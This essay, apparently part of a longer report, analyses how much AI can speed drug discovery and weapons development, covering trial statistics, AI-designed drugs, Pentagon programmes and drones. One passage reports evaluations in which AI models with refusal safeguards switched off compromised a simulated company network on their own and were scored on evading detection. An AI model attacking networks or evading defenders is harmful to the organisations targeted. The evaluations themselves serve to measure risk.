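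AI cannot learn to predict human responses without data about them, and those data are poor. Bender's 2021 lecture *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* contrasts the millions of clean measurements of molecules binding to proteins with the much smaller and messier data on living bodies. Whether a drug causes a side effect depends on the dose, the patient's genes and other medicines, and often on things nobody recorded. Researchers train models on the plentiful data, so a model may learn to predict a laboratory test that poorly predicts how patients will respond. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, likewise conclude that the quality of decisions about which compound to take forward matters more than speed or cost, and that AI had concentrated on how to make compounds rather than on which ones to make.

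Bender also recalls a 2001 forecast, made soon after scientists first read the human genome, that the number of drug targets would rise from 483 to between 3,000 and 10,000. By 2017 it was about 667. Much stronger AI models might get more out of the existing data than people have. But researchers can check a new test against only about a thousand approved drug molecules, plus the failures whose results companies will share. Beyond that, they must wait for more human trials to find out whether the test predicts human responses.

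### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

Optimists such as Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, reply that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Companies need huge trials to detect small benefits and weigh them against side effects. A drug that works very well can go through much faster, and his example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took about nine months. A delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once, would be compatible with his prediction of a century of progress in biology in a decade.

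The statistics support a good part of this. In a simple trial that compares a drug with a placebo, the number of patients needed is about 31/d², where d is the drug's benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level.) A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients. The length of the trial is then roughly

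enrolment time + follow-up of the last patient

plus some months to set it up and analyse the results. The table assumes that the trial enrols 30 patients a month and follows each for a year.

| Benefit (d) | Patients | Months to enrol | Months including follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 785 | 26 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 196 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 2 | 14 |

Doubling the benefit halves the length of this trial. Doubling it again saves only five months, because by then nearly all the time is follow-up.

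How long a trial has to follow patients depends on the disease. An infection may clear in a week, but a trial of a drug that slows dementia has to last long enough for untreated patients to get measurably worse. Trials that count deaths or heart attacks have to wait until enough of them happen. It takes about 630 deaths to show that a drug cuts deaths by a fifth, and about 65 to show that a drug halves them. If the disease kills 2% of patients a year, a trial with 1,000 patients sees at most 20 deaths a year, so testing even the drug that halves deaths takes more than three years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer drug trials.

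The COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly for reasons that do not apply to most drugs. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000 people in their trial within a few months, and because this was during a pandemic, the 170 infections they needed occurred quickly. Governments had also paid for much of the work in advance. An equally effective drug for a rare or slow disease would have taken far longer to prove.

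Testing for safety also requires a minimum number of patients. If none of n patients has a side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. In the trial of 196 patients, 98 receive the drug, so the trial could miss a reaction that kills one patient in 50. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 treated patients. For long-term drugs against non-life-threatening conditions, the international guideline ICH E1 calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. Doctors and patients accept more uncertainty when the disease is deadly and the benefit is large, so Amodei's argument is strongest for cancers and weakest for something like a pill to prevent heart disease.

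Companies can also redesign trials by merging phases, stopping early when the results are clear, or enrolling only patients whose genes suggest they will respond. They can measure a substitute that changes sooner than the final outcome, such as tumour size instead of survival. AI could help with all of this, but regulators would have to agree to it. Like a laboratory test, a substitute measure may not reliably predict what happens to patients, and researchers can check how well it does only with longer trials.

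Drugs for rare diseases give some idea of how much money smaller trials could save. Their phase III trials cost about a quarter as much as those for other drugs, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. If every phase III trial in Paul and colleagues' table cost a quarter as much, spending per approval would fall by 20%, nearly as much as if phase II success rose to 50%. If phase II success also rose to 50% and early work were free, an approval would cost about $316 million. But according to the same source, finding enough patients with a rare disease can take more time and effort, so smaller trials are not always quicker.

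Trials for common diseases can run short of patients too. If AI led to ten times as many trials for the same disease, each would enrol about three patients a month instead of 30, and the trial of 196 patients would take more than five years to fill. Choosing better drug candidates before phase I would therefore also shorten other companies' trials, because they would have more patients to enrol.

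## How AI-designed drugs have fared in trials

Human trials are beginning to show whether AI picks better drug candidates. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest to approval is a psoriasis pill, though the company that discovered it dislikes calling it an AI drug.

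### What counts as AI-designed

Companies apply the "AI" label to drugs for which AI chose the target, designed the molecule, did both, or matched an existing molecule to a new disease. The difference matters because, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, phase I mainly tests the molecule, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Trials of an AI-designed molecule with a familiar target therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can choose the right target for a disease.

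Most of the record is of that kind. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes programmes that IQVIA had verified as using AI. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and only a few did both.

| Drug and company | Target | Molecule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
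| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Chosen by AI | Designed by AI | Phase III began in September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Already known | Physics simulation with machine learning | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Already known | Antibody improved with AI | In phase III |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | None chosen in advance | Existing compound, matched to a disease by automated screening | Dropped after phase II |
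| Isomorphic Labs' candidates | Various | Designed by AI | Not yet in people |

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most informative case because its developer used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its software combined data from scarred tissue with published research and ranked a protein called TNIK as a leading target. A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from target discovery to a candidate in about 18 months and later tested the candidate for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

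Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the drug's first trial in patients. The phase IIa study randomly assigned 71 people in China to take a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 mL more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 mL. Approved drugs only slow the decline in lung function, so a real gain would be remarkable.

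The uncertainty is large, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 mL for 60 mg once a day and from −116 to 76 mL for placebo. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 mL, with an interval of very roughly −10 to 250 mL, which just includes zero, so the drug may have no effect. Focusing on the best of three dosing schedules also makes a lucky result more likely. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. These numbers are too small to show that the drug caused the difference, but liver toxicity was one of the main reasons patients stopped treatment.

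The phase III trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. If it divides them evenly, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.31 standard deviations, according to the formula in the previous section (31/d² patients). The difference in phase IIa was about twice that, so the new trial could probably detect a considerably smaller effect than the one seen in phase IIa, although lung function will vary more over a year than over 12 weeks.

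AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists 47 centres in China for Insilico's trial and gives October 2029 as the expected date of the main results, 37 months after the first patient's first dose. Subtracting a year of follow-up leaves about two years to enrol everyone, so each centre has to find one patient every three or four months. At 37 months, the trial will take about twice as long as Insilico spent finding the target and designing the drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a separate phase IIa trial, planned in 60 American patients, which would help show whether the results hold outside China.

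### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has had much stronger results, but it is less clearly an AI drug. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation that an approved psoriasis drug, deucravacitinib, already targets. The biotechnology company Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 after assessing more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and simulations of how molecules bind. Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion. Nimbus's head of R&D, Peter Tummino, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

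In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports a direct comparison with an older drug, in which 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led that trial, attributes the gap to zasocitinib acting more selectively on TYK2 and blocking an inflammatory signal for longer. Both are properties of the molecule, so the result is good evidence that computational design can improve on an existing drug, but not that it can find new targets.

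Zasocitinib also shows that a highly effective drug can still need large trials. By the usual calculation, about two dozen patients would be enough to show a difference as large as 70% against 12%. Takeda's application rests on phase III data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The company needed most of them to compare the drug with other treatments and to look for side effects, since people may take a psoriasis pill for years. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound.

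GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, faces a similar wait. It has the same target, TSLP, as an approved asthma drug. Generate Biomedicines used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Two phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, began in January 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, enrolment will not finish until the first half of 2028.

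### The drugs that failed

Recursion built its business on using automated microscopes and software to find drugs that make diseased cells look healthy. REC-994, its most advanced drug, was an existing compound that it tested against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. In a year-long phase II trial, brain scans suggested a benefit at the higher dose. The apparent benefit disappeared with longer follow-up, and in May 2025 Recursion dropped the drug along with other clinical programmes. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists limited efficacy in REC-994's trials as one cause of the company's restructuring. Rentosertib's early results also come from a small trial, which was much shorter than REC-994's.

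The same review describes two other setbacks. Exscientia stopped developing a drug that blocks the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. In all three cases, the main problem was that the drug did too little for the disease or seemed likely to do too little.

But some AI-designed molecules have failed on safety. Schrödinger, which makes physics-based design software of the kind Nimbus used, halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. Other drugs are harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites DSP-1181, which its developers dropped after phase I even though it appeared safe. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether a drug only has to prove safe in phase I or also has to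 move on to phase II.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Alphabet set up to build on AlphaFold, has no trial results. It raised $5 billion in November 2026, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said it was still moving its first programmes towards clinical trials. The $7.1 billion from the two rounds would pay for six to eight approved drugs at the industry's usual spending per approval, so the company can afford many failures.

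### Success rates so far

The most cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, who in 2024 examined 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, of these drugs, 21 of the 24 that had completed phase I succeeded, as did four of the ten that had completed phase II.

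| Phase | AI drugs, 2024 count | AI drugs at small companies, IQVIA 2026 | Industry average | Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 88% (21 of 24) | 75% | 52% | 35% |
| II | 40% (4 of 10) | About the same as similar companies | 29% | 21% |
| III | No results | Too few to analyse | About 70% in 2010 | 56% |

The phase I result is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the true success rate were 52%, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes less than one time in a thousand. Selection could still explain part of the result. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that much of the data came from the companies themselves, which may publicise successes more readily than failures, and that companies defined "AI-discovered" differently.

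The phase II result could easily be luck, since a true success rate of 29% would produce four or more successes in ten about a third of the time. About half of the AI drugs' trials were in cancer, where *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* finds lower success rates in both phases. Given their mix of diseases, the AI drugs may therefore have done better than a comparison with the industry average suggests, but ten drugs are too few to establish that. Telling a true rate of 40% from one of 29% would take about 140 completed phase II programmes.

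IQVIA's 2026 comparison is better designed because it matches AI programmes with others at companies of the same type and size, and covers only the latest three years. Roland argues that AI companies are not simply pushing weak drugs through phase I, because their phase II success rate would then have dropped below that of their peers, and it did not. The group of AI programmes is still small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

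If phase I success rose from 54% to 75% across the industry and nothing else changed, a drug entering phase I would have a 16% chance of approval instead of 12%, and spending per approval in the previous section's cost table would fall by about 13%. Raising phase II success to 50% would save more, at 22%.

PitchBook, which tracks private companies, suggests that better choice of targets may explain the high phase I success rate (quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*). That seems unlikely, since better targets should mainly improve phase II results. Better molecules are a simpler explanation, and they fit what most of these companies used AI for.

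### Time saved before human trials

Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate ready for animal safety tests, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. It makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme, while chemists elsewhere often make thousands. These are the company's own figures, and the average time excludes programmes that never produced a candidate. A candidate found quickly may also never reach trials. Of the 31 candidates Insilico has nominated, 13 have been cleared for human testing, though some of the others may be too recent to have got that far.

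If every company matched this speed, the discovery stages in the cost table would take 15 months instead of 4.5 years, and the whole path would shorten from 13.5 years to just over ten. If spending on those stages stayed the same, the capitalised cost would fall by only about 5%, because most of the waiting comes later. Making fewer molecules would save more, up to the 25% of spending that goes to all discovery work.

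### Whether trials are getting faster

IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials across the industry took longer overall in 2025 and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster, but they tend to be slow and made up a larger share of all trials, which cancelled out the gain.

General-purpose AI agents can probably help soonest in the gaps between trials, when companies analyse results, write documents, raise money and decide whether to continue. Much of this is desk work. Novo Nordisk has said that Claude lets it draft clinical study reports in minutes instead of weeks. People still have to check the drafts, and a faster report saves time only if nothing else is holding up the next trial. Isomorphic uses its own agents alongside its simulation models to reason about biological systems, but it has not published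 a comparison showing how much they add.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to show that an AI model is reliable enough for the particular decision it supports. The guidance covers evidence about safety, effectiveness and quality but not drug discovery, so a company can use any AI to find a molecule. Zasocitinib is under priority review, which aims for six months instead of the usual ten. The FDA grants priority review for a drug's expected medical benefit, regardless of how the drug was discovered.

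In 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many of these tests, starting with antibodies. In the cost table, preclinical tests take a year in total and account for 7% of spending per approval, so abolishing them could directly save at most that much. A replacement that predicted human responses better would be worth more.

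Simulated control groups could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A company trains a model on past patients and uses it to predict how each new participant would do on placebo. Replacing the placebo group entirely is risky, since new patients may differ from old ones in ways the model misses. A safer method keeps a real placebo group and uses the predictions to account for some of the variation between patients. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is R, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction R². In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method for phase II and III trials.

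With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 785 patients needs 589. At 30 patients a month, that shortens a 38-month trial by six and a half months. A trial of a more effective drug, with 196 patients and a year of follow-up, would be less than two months shorter. The method also doesn't reduce the number of people who must take a drug before rare side effects show up.

### When newer AI will have a record

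All the drugs with late-stage results began with AI that is now old. Nimbus identified zasocitinib two years before ChatGPT, and the 2024 count includes drugs that entered trials as early as 2015. Those systems were mostly specialised tools for predicting how molecules behave. They could not process thousands of papers and generate arguments about which target to pursue, as current agents can. The drugs' ordinary phase II results are therefore weak evidence about what current agents will achieve.

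But better evidence will take years. If an agent started looking for a target in December 2026 and worked at Insilico's pace, it would have a candidate by early or mid-2028. After a year of animal tests and four years of phase I and II trials, the average in the cost table, the first proper test of the target it chose would be complete in about 2033. Approval would come in about 2037. A company could learn sooner by running small, early trials in patients, especially for diseases where a benefit shows within weeks.

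## Which parts of weapons development AI could speed up

A large new weapon takes about as long to develop as a new drug and, as with drugs, much of that time goes on physical tests and official approval. Armed forces then need large numbers of the weapon and crews trained to use it. Small drones and software can take much less time, so the value of AI research labour depends heavily on the kind of weapon.

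The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), by Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, which together will cost over $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. In 43 of them, some units could already operate and maintain the weapon. Reaching that point took an average of 11 years from the start of the programme. Another 17 programmes are expected to take about 12.4 years. That estimate is probably optimistic, because several programmes have postponed the tests and production decisions that must come first but have largely kept their final dates.

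### From requirement to fielding

A weapons programme starts with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon has to do. It ends with fielding, which means building the weapon in quantity and delivering it to units, where trained people use it. Officials have to approve most moves from one step to the next.

| Step | Mostly thinking | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Studying threats, comparing options | Agreement among commanders, money from Congress |
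| Design | Drawings, simulations, software | Measurements of new materials and parts |
| Prototype | Build instructions, diagnosing faults | Parts, workshops, skilled workers |
| Testing | Planning tests, analysing results | Test ranges, working aircraft or ships, spare parts |
| Production | Planning the factory, managing suppliers | Factories, materials, experienced workers |
| Fielding | Manuals, training courses, maintenance plans | Finished weapons, instructors, time to train |

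An agent could draft a requirement in an afternoon, but securing the funding would take much longer. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO criticises a budget process that requires officials to secure long-term funding before they know what the armed forces need.

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $179 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, and $205 billion for procurement, which pays for finished weapons. Little of the $179 billion is for research in the everyday sense. In the previous year's request, science and technology made up about $17 billion of the $143 billion in the same category, or 12%. Most of the rest was for engineering, prototypes and tests.

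Software is a small part of the cost too, at least in the programmes that track it. GAO puts it at 2.9% of the total for StormBreaker, a guided bomb, and at under 1% for two Army aircraft. But software can still cause long delays. StormBreaker is two years late entering service on the F-35 fighter, and programme officials say problems with the F-35's own software could add two more. AI that wrote reliable code faster might therefore save years while hardly changing the budget.

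### Aircraft, missiles and ships

A shortage of engineering capacity does slow some large military programmes. The Navy's new Explorer-class surveillance ships will tow underwater listening equipment. The shipbuilder must complete the functional design, which covers the ship's structure and the layout of its main systems, before starting construction. In January 2026 that design was about 20% complete, and a shortage of engineering resources had delayed a planned review by almost a year.

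If AI had finished the design in January 2026, the first ship could arrive in January 2030 instead of July 2031, since the Navy estimates that construction takes 48 months. That would save 18 of the remaining 66 months, or about a quarter. The saving could be larger, because the Navy has yet to settle a new schedule and the July 2031 date may slip. It could also be smaller, because the shipyard's workforce has to grow by over 50% by 2028 to build the ships.

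Testing is harder to shorten. By early 2026, the Air Force had made nine test flights of its new nuclear-armed cruise missile in about 15 months. It had to make 27 more before operational testing, due to start in September 2027. At the earlier pace those flights would take nearly four years, but the programme had about 20 months. GAO reports that the old aircraft supporting the tests were often not ready to fly, which delayed the missile's entry into service by four months.

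Simulation could replace some test flights. A "digital twin" is a computer model of a particular weapon, kept up to date with measurements from the real one. Only four of the 48 programmes GAO reviewed were developing or planning a digital twin that met GAO's standard. The Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability programme cited as obstacles the cost of tools and skilled staff, and the time needed to build an accurate model and connect it to older systems. AI could do much of this work, since most of it is programming and data handling.

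Like the laboratory drug tests that Scannell and Bosley discuss, a simulation is useful only if its results match reality. Engineers can trust one for small changes to an aircraft that has already flown many times. With a new kind of missile, they need real flights to find out where the simulation is wrong.

The T-7A, a training jet for fighter pilots, shows that an aircraft designed quickly can still take many years to develop and test. Boeing used detailed computer models to get from a concept to a flying prototype in about three years, with the first flight in 2016. The Air Force now expects to finish operational testing of the jet's initial capabilities in April 2028. GAO attributes the latest delays to extra engineering analysis, slow software development, and shortages of maintenance staff and spare parts that kept test aircraft on the ground. AI could plausibly help with the analysis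 and the software, but people would still have to repair the aircraft.

AI has less scope to speed up submarine construction. The next batch of the Navy's Virginia class will have very few design changes, yet shipbuilders complete only about one submarine a year, half the Navy's target. This is because suppliers deliver late and there are too few experienced workers. The first submarine of the larger Columbia class is at least 18 months late, and adding workers helps only up to a point, because they have little room to move as the hull fills with equipment.

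AI could help solve some problems in factories. Missing, inconsistent and unclear work instructions held up production of the Army's new hypersonic missile, delaying a delivery by at least six months. AI agents could probably write and check work instructions, with help from people who know the production line.

A weapon can enter service late even after it is finished. The Air Force has been receiving its new MH-139A helicopter but has too few available to retrain pilots who fly the old model, and the helicopter will enter service at least 14 months behind schedule.

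The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to produce a working prototype or start production within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. For most weapons, GAO counts a technology as mature only once a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. AI researchers could suggest more promising technologies or find faults sooner, but a technology would still need that trial to count as mature. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years, so choosing proven parts may save more time than designing new ones faster.

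### Drones that change every few weeks

Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, many of them small attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. When Russian forces find a way to jam one version, the drone's operators tell the manufacturer, which may change the radio, software or other parts within weeks. A manufacturer that released a new version every six weeks would produce about 95 versions in the 11 years a large American programme takes to deliver its first.

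GAO recommends that the Pentagon adopt this kind of development, starting with the simplest useful version, giving it to users quickly and improving it using their feedback. Nearly all of the 48 programmes it reviewed collected feedback from users or planned to, but only 16 were building or planning such a first version. A navy can hardly develop a whole submarine this way, but it can try out new equipment on the submarines it already has.

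AI can shorten the engineering part of a drone redesign, such as working out from video and operators' reports why a version failed and then rewriting its software. Suppose a redesign takes six weeks, with two spent on engineering and four on getting parts, assembling drones and retraining operators. If AI made the engineering instant, the redesign would take four weeks. If each version works for ten weeks before the enemy learns to counter it, and the redesign starts only then, the army would have an effective drone 71% of the time instead of 63%.

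That gain could matter a lot at the front, but it is much smaller than the gain from AI in mathematics. It would be larger if the manufacturer could make the change through a software update, without new parts. The enemy can use AI too, and might then find a way to counter each version in five weeks instead of ten. The effective share would then fall to 56%, lower than before either side had AI.

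### Software and cyber operations

Software can be slow to develop even though it needs no factory or test range. OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, is mainly software. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not using feedback from users and that unresolved problems were piling up. AI could have written the code faster, but it would still have needed that feedback to build what users wanted.

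Cyber operations are closer to pure thinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, which had stronger security than one a model had beaten in April and no deliberate way in. Both models in the title compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than an hour and a half of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that this model succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

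The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. That would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again for $168.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its simulated network attacks but scored only 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%, so the newer model had barely improved at this skill, which an undefended network doesn't require. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets, but Irregular still concluded that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk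 to real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Many copies of an AI can work on cyber operations at once, and each can usually find out quickly and cheaply whether an attempt has worked. The economics are similar to those of computer-checked proofs, where failed attempts cost little. In a real operation, though, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then fix the vulnerability and block every other copy too. A government also has to learn about the particular network it wants to enter and get legal authority to act.

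Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and formal proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw. But people still have to confirm and install many of the repairs. When Anthropic's model searched open-source software, thousands of its reports of serious flaws were left waiting for expert review. Cheaper thinking may therefore help attackers more than defenders for a while, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

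### The dual-use problem

Biology and chemistry have a similar problem. A model that helps chemists avoid dangerous side effects has to recognise which substances are likely to harm people. Its developers cannot remove that knowledge without making the model worse at designing medicines. Policymakers use the term "dual-use" for knowledge and equipment that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows countries to work with toxic chemicals for purposes such as medicine, industry or protection, in types and quantities that suit those purposes, but not for use as weapons. Purpose is harder for an AI company to judge, because it often sees only a question. A toxicologist checking a new drug and a person planning harm might ask for much the same information. A company that loosens its filter to avoid blocking legitimate research will therefore also let through some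 requests it should refuse.

A company can reduce the conflict by giving verified laboratories more access than anonymous users, as long as the model stays on the company's computers. Once people can download a model and run it themselves, they can also try to remove its restrictions.

Clinical trials greatly slow drug development but offer little protection against weapons, because someone who wants to hurt people has no reason to run them. That person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid attracting attention. Governments can therefore limit the danger by controlling materials and equipment, even as expert advice becomes cheap. The protection this gives is hard to measure, because nobody can responsibly let people try to make a weapon with a model's help. Evaluators use harmless substitute tasks instead, and have to guess how well the results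 apply to real weapons.

### What governments use and what they plan

The Pentagon's largest deployment of AI is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. In early 2025, only about 80,000 were using generative AI. The figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million, so the officials may have been counting different things.

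Most of this use has little to do with designing weapons. In *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes it as a push into everyday military work, and Harper mentions back-office tasks. Staff had built 100,000 agents by April.

Even so, AI may be able to help weapons programmes soonest with office work. Forty of the 48 programmes in GAO's review reported staffing problems, and one had lost 38% of its core staff in a year. Another needs eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to be useful. A new copy of an approved model could start the same day, though it would still have to learn about the programme from the programme's documents.

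AI would also need access to secret information, because much weapons design depends on it. The Pentagon plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, according to Harper, but GenAI.mil was still on an unclassified network in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, warned that the department did not have enough computing capacity and should choose models no larger than each job requires.

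The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved for unclassified work. Updating a product that has already passed should be quicker. The strategy's Open Arsenal project aims to turn intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons within hours. That seems possible for a software change to an existing weapon, but not for anything a factory has to build.

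The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, leads a broader programme called the Genesis Mission. It began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the programme's aims as energy, discovery science and national security. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that 297 projects had been chosen by October 2026. These projects have been funded but not finished, so they provide little evidence yet about productivity.

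Technology companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). If all of it went on an agent that costs $6 to $60 for an hour's worth of programming, roughly the range for Claude Opus 4.7, it would buy 40 to 400 million hours, or 20,000 to 200,000 years of full-time work. The laboratories probably could not find enough experiments to keep so many researchers usefully busy, except in fields that depend mostly on computing.

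The source of the rest of the money therefore matters. Darío Gil, the programme's head, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If a laboratory paid for AI by cutting its experiments, it could have more ideas but less capacity to test them.

Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, together lead 13 Genesis Mission projects. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) lists their subjects as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, none of which is a weapon. Separately, Los Alamos moved a supercomputer running OpenAI's models to a classified network in August 2025 and opened it to researchers from the three weapons laboratories.

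AI may suit these laboratories unusually well. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so scientists there already depend on simulations, which they check against smaller experiments and data from past tests. But production is again much slower than research. Congress has required the weapons complex to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, and officials have said it will miss that deadline because the factories will not be ready.

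China's government put scientific research first among the areas for AI in its national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Chinese arms makers and military researchers also build on commercial models. The state-owned company Norinco has shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. However, the scenarios are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and planning a battle is different from developing a weapon. China's armed forces publish less about their everyday use of AI than the Pentagon does. Outsiders mostly see announcements, research papers and purchase notices, which are better evidence of what the armed forces want than of what their units have.

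## Whether a research lead becomes a military lead

Every country's weapons programmes have to wait for tests and factories, but a country far ahead in AI might still gain a growing military lead over its rivals. Some strategists expect such a lead to become decisive, so that no rival could resist the leader by force. They think the leader's far larger supply of research labour would produce years of weapons progress in months, too quickly for rivals to respond.

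In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army roughly matched the coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But by 1991 the coalition had already done the slow work of building better weapons and training people to use them.

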